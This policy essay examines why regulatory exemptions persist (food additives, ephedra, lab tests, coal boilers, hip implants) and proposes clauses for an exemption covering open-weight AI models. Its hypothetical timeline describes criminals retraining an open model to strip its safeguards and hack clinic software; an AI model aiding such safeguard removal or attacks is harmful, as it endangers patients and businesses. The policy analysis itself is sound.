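The table can't show how often exemptions end badly, because people remember most of these cases for what went wrong. Disasters produce hearings, lawsuits and court records, but few people write histories of soap, which Congress left out of cosmetics law in 1938. The rows also cover very different numbers of products. One covers only ephedra, a single herb, while another covers more than 300 types of low-risk device, and Rogers found no good evidence that exempting those devices hurt anyone.

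We could also make the opposite mistake and judge a harmful product safe. If an undisclosed food ingredient slightly raised the risk of a common cancer, nobody would have noticed, and the ingredient would look as harmless as soap.

The lags also understate how long exemptions last, because they leave out the most persistent exemptions, which have not ended. The six lasting reversals took about 1, 8, 8, 11, more than 20 and 51 years, a median of nine and a half. Laboratory tests have gone 16 years since 2010 without a lasting reversal. Including them raises the median to 11, and each additional unfinished case would raise it further.

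Dating the first strong evidence takes judgement too. The lag for trans fat falls to 11 years if counted from the 2004 petition instead of the studies of the early 1990s. The lag for e-cigarettes rises to three years if counted from 2016, when student vaping was already common. The order of the cases barely changes either way, and the differences between them still help in judging why some exemptions lasted.

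### Statutes and courts

An exemption in a statute should be the hardest kind to remove, because only a legislature can rewrite it. The food exemption is consistent with this, having lasted nearly 70 years according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026).

Compounding does not fit. Congress wrote that exemption in 1997 and tightened it 14 months after a doctor in Nashville reported the first case of the outbreak. Laboratory tests don't fit either, because no statute clearly exempted them. Their exemption was the FDA's own policy, which the agency tried and failed to end.

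The FDA used enforcement discretion to excuse both e-cigarettes and laboratory tests from review, and a single federal judge ruled on each exemption. The e-cigarette exemption was struck down because the tobacco law plainly required review. The exemption for laboratory tests survived because the judge in that case thought device law had never covered them. Courts mostly held the agencies to the text of the law, which helped or hurt an exemption depending on what Congress had written.

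Judges can also read the same text differently, as two appeals courts did in August 2026 over flavoured e-cigarettes, so a company that can choose where to sue has some control over how long its exemption lasts.

### The burden of proof

The EPA had the burden of proof against asbestos and methylene chloride, and lost both times. The best evidence that this burden matters comes from surgical mesh for prolapse, which the FDA ordered off the market three years after shifting the burden to manufacturers.

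But the FDA also had the burden of proof on ephedra, and it won within eight years of its advisers' recommendation. It only had to show that the risk outweighed a very small benefit, whereas the EPA had to estimate the cost of every milder alternative to a ban. What an authority must prove seems to matter at least as much as whether it has the burden of proof.

The burden of producing evidence also explains little about why officials start late. The FDA could have required manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to produce the evidence at any time, and it still took eight years.

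### Missing records and slow harm

Because reporting was not required, the FDA could not find the laboratory tests that biotin might distort, and for years it could not find the complaints in Metabolife's files.

A register helps officials find a problem, but they still have to decide to act, and in several of these cases that took longer than finding the problem. Everybody knew where asbestos was and what it did, and Australia's registry flagged the ASR XL hip implant two months after its American clearance, so missing information does not explain why those exemptions lasted.

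Slow and diffuse harm is a better explanation, though it has exceptions too. Trans fat and asbestos kill through common or late diseases, and their lags are the longest in the table. By contrast, state officials traced the contaminated steroid injections within nine days. Yet NECC's injections had already made a far smaller number of people ill in 2002, also quickly and with unusual symptoms, and the authorities let the pharmacy keep operating for ten years.

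The e-cigarette case is the most encouraging. Any disease that students get from vaping may take decades to appear, but the government already ran a yearly survey of how many students vaped. The survey showed an early sign of trouble, so the judge did not have to wait for students to get sick.

### Markets that came to depend on the exemption

This explanation fits the most cases. The health department's January 2021 plan to exempt 83 types of device was dropped within three months, before any company had built a business on it. The policy on laboratory tests lasted 48 years, long enough for an industry to grow under it, and the judge then counted that industry's size against the FDA. The 1989 asbestos ban threatened products in wide use, while the 2024 ban covered only the few uses that were left.

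Ephedra is the main exception, because Metabolife lost despite its size. But by 2004, a state ban, lawsuits and the loss of the largest specialty retailer were already breaking up the industry that depended on ephedra.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik found something similar in other kinds of law. His book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation after they passed. He found that the ones that lasted had destroyed the old "policy subsystem", the settled network of officials and interest groups around an issue. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he added that durable policies build coalitions with a stake in them, lead firms to make investments that are hard to undo, and weaken the policies' opponents.

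Patashnik explained how good reforms survive, but an exemption can last in the same way without anyone planning it. It creates an industry and gives that industry a reason to invest. It also weakens critics, because nobody has to collect the evidence they would need.

He also cited research finding that a government programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, and that one that survives the decade is much more likely to continue unchanged. Because the research covers government programmes, it is only a loose guide to exemptions. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes the same research and says programmes last partly because the public often comes to accept an existing law as a fixed fact.

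Popular support for a change is not enough to overcome this. Five in six American adults want government and business to do more about chemical safety and transparency, according to a Pew survey that CSPI cites, yet the food exemption remains. Patashnik thinks organised interest groups matter more than polls, because they notice how a policy hurts them even when the details are buried in a regulation.

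### How exempting old products keeps them in use

Coal power provides the clearest measurement of a grandfather clause's effects. In 1977 Congress required new coal boilers to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions sharply, which in practice meant installing expensive equipment called scrubbers. It exempted existing boilers unless their owners modified them substantially. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of service.

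More than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* attributes this to the "old plant effect". A rule that applies only to new plants makes them more expensive, so an owner gains less by replacing an old one.

Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences between the boilers and for other sulphur rules. Exempt boilers ran about 800 more hours a year and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year, a large difference given how few boilers close in any year. The researchers estimated that exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less sulphur dioxide under the rule. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate of the damage from the extra emissions was up to $65 billion in 1998, the worst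 year. The effect was smaller in states with strict sulphur rules of their own.

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, studied how much an owner could change an old plant without losing its exemption. The Bush administration had widened the permitted changes, arguing that this would help the environment by encouraging modernisation. Nash and Revesz agreed that it encouraged some useful modernisation, but found that it also discouraged some that would otherwise have happened. They concluded that grandfathering without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness to owners does not justify it.

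The EU's exemption for AI systems already on the market has the same weakness, because providers keep it as long as they don't significantly change a system's design. American state rules also matter, because strict states limited the damage from the coal exemption. They could not have done so if Congress had overridden their laws.

### A clause for each obstacle

Legislators can prepare for most of these obstacles when they write the exemption, which is the cheapest time to do it.

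| Obstacle | Clause | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do not know which products are exempt | Makers register first, and an unregistered product is not exempt | Paperwork; dishonest makers stay away |
| Harm is slow, or nobody reports it | Makers report serious incidents | Many vague reports, and staff to read them |
| A market comes to depend on the exemption | An expiry date | Uncertainty for investors |
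| The authority must prove danger | Makers justify each renewal | Small firms struggle; applications pile up |
| Products change while they are exempt | A capability trigger, which ends the exemption for any product above a set level of ability | Tests can be wrong |
| Injured people cannot collect from a small firm | Required insurance | Insurers may refuse rare, very large risks |

A register's success depends on the penalty for not registering. The FDA's 2026 food proposal does not make registration a condition of the exemption. A rule that did would make it illegal for a company to sell a product under the exemption without registering it.

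Used alone, incident reports are the weakest of the six, because many contain as little detail as those in Metabolife's files. A duty to report also gives a company a reason not to look hard for problems. Reports work better alongside data that officials collect regularly, like the student survey or the Australian hip registry.

Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, and wrote that a temporary law was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". The modern argument for expiry dates is about fairness. *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018) starts from zoning law, under which a city can sometimes ban an existing business, such as an adult bookshop, if it first lets the owner stay open long enough to recover the investment. The paper proposes starting that period early. A government that expects to restrict gas-fired power in 30 years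 would announce the restriction now, so that investors could plan for it and would have weaker grounds to object.

With a five-year term, evidence that arrives at a random time waits an average of two and a half years for the next decision, and at most five. That compares well with the lags in the first table, but only if officials are willing to refuse renewal, and often they are not. *Regulatory Exit* (Ruhl and Salzman, 2015) gives the example of grazing permits on federal land, which expire after ten years but which officials routinely renew for the same ranchers, often for decades. Patashnik even recommends short terms to lawmakers who want a programme to last, if it will quickly win a strong constituency, because the beneficiaries will then demand renewal. An expiry date could similarly help an exemption last if a rich industry benefits from it.

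Requiring makers to justify renewal is the natural answer to that, but reviewing their applications takes a lot of staff time. If 300 AI models are exempt and each must renew every two years, regulators would receive 150 applications a year. If each takes 20 hours to review, the average the Supreme Court cited for a 510(k) submission, two officials could handle them all. If each takes 1,200 hours, the figure for premarket approval, regulators would need about 100 officials. The FDA's experience with 25 million tobacco applications suggests that regulators should plan for more applications than they expect. Letting makers apply as a group would reduce the work, although firms that contributed nothing would also benefit.

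Ruhl and Salzman describe a federal scheme that combines several of these ideas. Anyone who wants to put dredged soil or fill into American waters needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. For routine work, the Corps can issue a general permit, which covers a category of projects with little or no paperwork. The projects must be similar and do minimal harm, both individually and combined. A general permit can last at most five years, and the Corps can revoke it if the work turns out to do damage. General permits now meet more than 90% of the demand for permits. The limit on combined harm is valuable because a product can do very little damage in each use but a lot in total, as trans fat did.

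Ruhl and Salzman's main proposal is for governments leaving a field, which is nearly the reverse of ending an exemption, but it also applies here. A statute would let an agency adjust a programme later, and would require it to reconsider the programme at fixed intervals and defend its choice. That power would have helped the FDA, which lost its court case over laboratory tests because the judge found no such power in the law. Ruhl and Salzman admit that the reviews would take staff time and that agencies might usually leave programmes unchanged.

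### Where AI differs from hips and asbestos

Companies replace AI models much faster than boilers or hip implants. This makes an expiry date fairer, because a developer may recover most of its investment within a couple of years. It also makes exempting a whole class more dangerous, because the exemption stays in place while the models in the class change. For example, Moonshot's open-weight model became far better at hacking in one generation. The chain of earlier devices behind the ASR XL hip implant took more than five decades to form, and AI developers could produce one as long far sooner.

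Thresholds go out of date for the same reason, and can end up too high or too low. The AI Now Institute pointed out in 2024 that the threshold of 10^26 computing operations in an earlier White House order was just above what the largest model then in use had required, so the reporting rule covered no existing system. A trigger based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on how much computing went into it.

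Hosted models, which the developer runs on its own machines and customers reach over the internet, can leave far better records than any earlier exempt product. A company that hosts a model can count its uses, which the FDA could not do for devices, and search old conversations for newly discovered problems. But the logs usually show only what the model wrote, not what happened afterwards. The AI Now Institute also stresses that the user of an AI system is often an employer, bank or hospital, and that the people it is used to judge may not know about it. People who don't know a system was used are unlikely to report that it harmed them. Searching users' conversations also seriously intrudes on their privacy.

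A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these records, because anyone can run a copy privately. Companies that host open models for paying customers still have logs, so a reporting duty could apply to those companies.

Publishing a model's weights also rules out a recall, because nobody can collect the copies the way inspectors collected the elixir in 1937. An expiry date or a suspension therefore protects people only from later models. Any clause meant to stop the current model has to take effect before its weights are published.

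### An open-weight exemption written two ways

The White House has not published the terms of its reported exemption, so both versions here are invented. In the simple version, a law exempts from government testing any model whose developer makes the weights public. The longer version adds conditions:

1. Before publishing, the developer registers the model and files its results on tests that the testing agency names, including tests of how well it can break into computer systems. An unregistered model is not exempt.
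2. The exemption covers only models that score below a line, which the agency can raise or lower. A model at or above the line goes through the same testing as a closed one before its weights come out.
3. Developers, and companies that host the model for others, report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.
4. The exemption ends after two years. The agency may renew it if developers, alone or as a group, show that exempt models have added little to the harm people could already do.
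5. If the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that exempt models are contributing to serious harm, it may suspend the exemption for new releases and order hosting companies to withdraw a model. It does not have to show that a milder step would fail.
6. A company that earns more than a set amount from a published model must insure against harm to others.

The agency could set the limit in the second condition at the abilities of closed models it has already tested, once software makers have had time to fix the weaknesses those tests exposed. This would keep the sensible part of the present policy, which relies on open models trailing closed ones, without assuming that they always will.

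Suppose a developer builds an open model that can break into a common brand of appointment software for medical clinics. The outcome depends on the version of the law and on whether the required tests detect this ability.

| Time | Simple exemption | Longer version, tests catch the skill | Longer version, tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | The developer publishes the weights | The model scores above the line and goes to government testers | The developer registers the model and publishes the weights |
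| Month 2 | Criminals retrain a copy to remove its safeguards | Testers find the flaw and warn the software's maker | Criminals retrain a copy to remove its safeguards |
| Month 4 | Criminals shut down 12 clinics, and nobody suspects the model | The maker has issued a fix, and the developer publishes the weights | Criminals shut down 12 clinics, and a hosting company finds related requests in its logs and reports them |
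| Month 6 | A security firm traces the attacks to the model | Clinics that have not installed the fix are still at risk | The agency suspends the exemption for new models |
| Month 9 | The developer publishes a more capable successor, untested | The successor goes to testers if it scores above the line | The successor goes to testers before release |
| Month 24 | The exemption continues until legislators change it | The exemption ends unless developers justify renewal | The exemption has stayed suspended, and developers must justify a new term |

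The longer version saves the 12 clinics only if the tests work. If they fail, officials still learn of the problem about two months earlier, and the successor does not go out untested. Even that depends on luck, because criminals who ran the copy on their own computers would leave nothing in a hosting company's logs. The first report would then have to come from the clinics, which have no duty to report under these conditions and may not know that the attackers used AI.

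Insurance helps little here. The developer may have earned nothing from the model, and would then have no insurance. If every developer were required to have it, a university laboratory would have to insure against the acts of strangers who had altered its work, and it is hard to see who would sell such a policy. Insurance suits hosted products better, because the seller has income and some control over their use.

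The simple version also looks worse here than the actual policy might, because the administration could change a White House policy in a day. A statute would be slower to change but harder for a later administration to weaken.

### The case against these clauses

Testing requirements would burden small developers most, because a set of tests costs roughly the same for a laboratory of five people as for a company with billions in revenue, and only the company has lawyers to file the results. The AI Now Institute favours more documentation, but accepts that it could make development slower and more expensive, and that start-ups may fear it would give larger rivals an advantage. The institute also lists weaker competition among the drawbacks of the FDA's system. Lighter review does have benefits, as Rogers found many more new firms after the FDA relaxed the rules for some devices. Companies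 that sell closed models would benefit from a rule that slowed free alternatives, and are likely to lobby for one.

Expiry dates can also end a good exemption by accident, since a harmless category loses its exemption if renewal requires a vote and Congress is deadlocked. Firms that build on an exempt product would have to plan for that risk. Bialek and colleagues accept that treating older products more gently reduces uncertainty for investors, and that efficiency or fairness can sometimes justify it. Leaving renewal to an agency avoids the deadlock but gives officials more power over the industry.

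An agency that can suspend an exemption on reasonable grounds will sometimes do so wrongly, because it misuses the power or gets the facts wrong. In 2019 Massachusetts halted sales of all vaping products over injuries that came mostly from illicit cannabis cartridges. A short limit on any suspension, after which the agency must publish its evidence or let the exemption resume, would reduce the damage. However, a company's lawyers could try to stall until the limit runs out.

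The strongest objection to the open-weight version is that an American law cannot make the Chinese developers of the best open models register. The law could still stop American companies from hosting an unregistered model, but anyone could download the weights from abroad. The objection is weaker when the first open model with a dangerous skill is American, since even a two-month delay gives defenders time to make repairs.

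These costs are a good reason not to attach every clause to every exemption. Requiring hospital bed makers to justify their exemption every two years would waste time, because the product changes slowly, an injured patient knows what broke, and the maker can recall it. Open-weight models powerful enough to do serious harm have none of these advantages. For a model well below that level, a short registration form would probably be enough. The government could also run the tests free of charge for developers who cannot afford them, which would move much of the cost from small laboratories to taxpayers.
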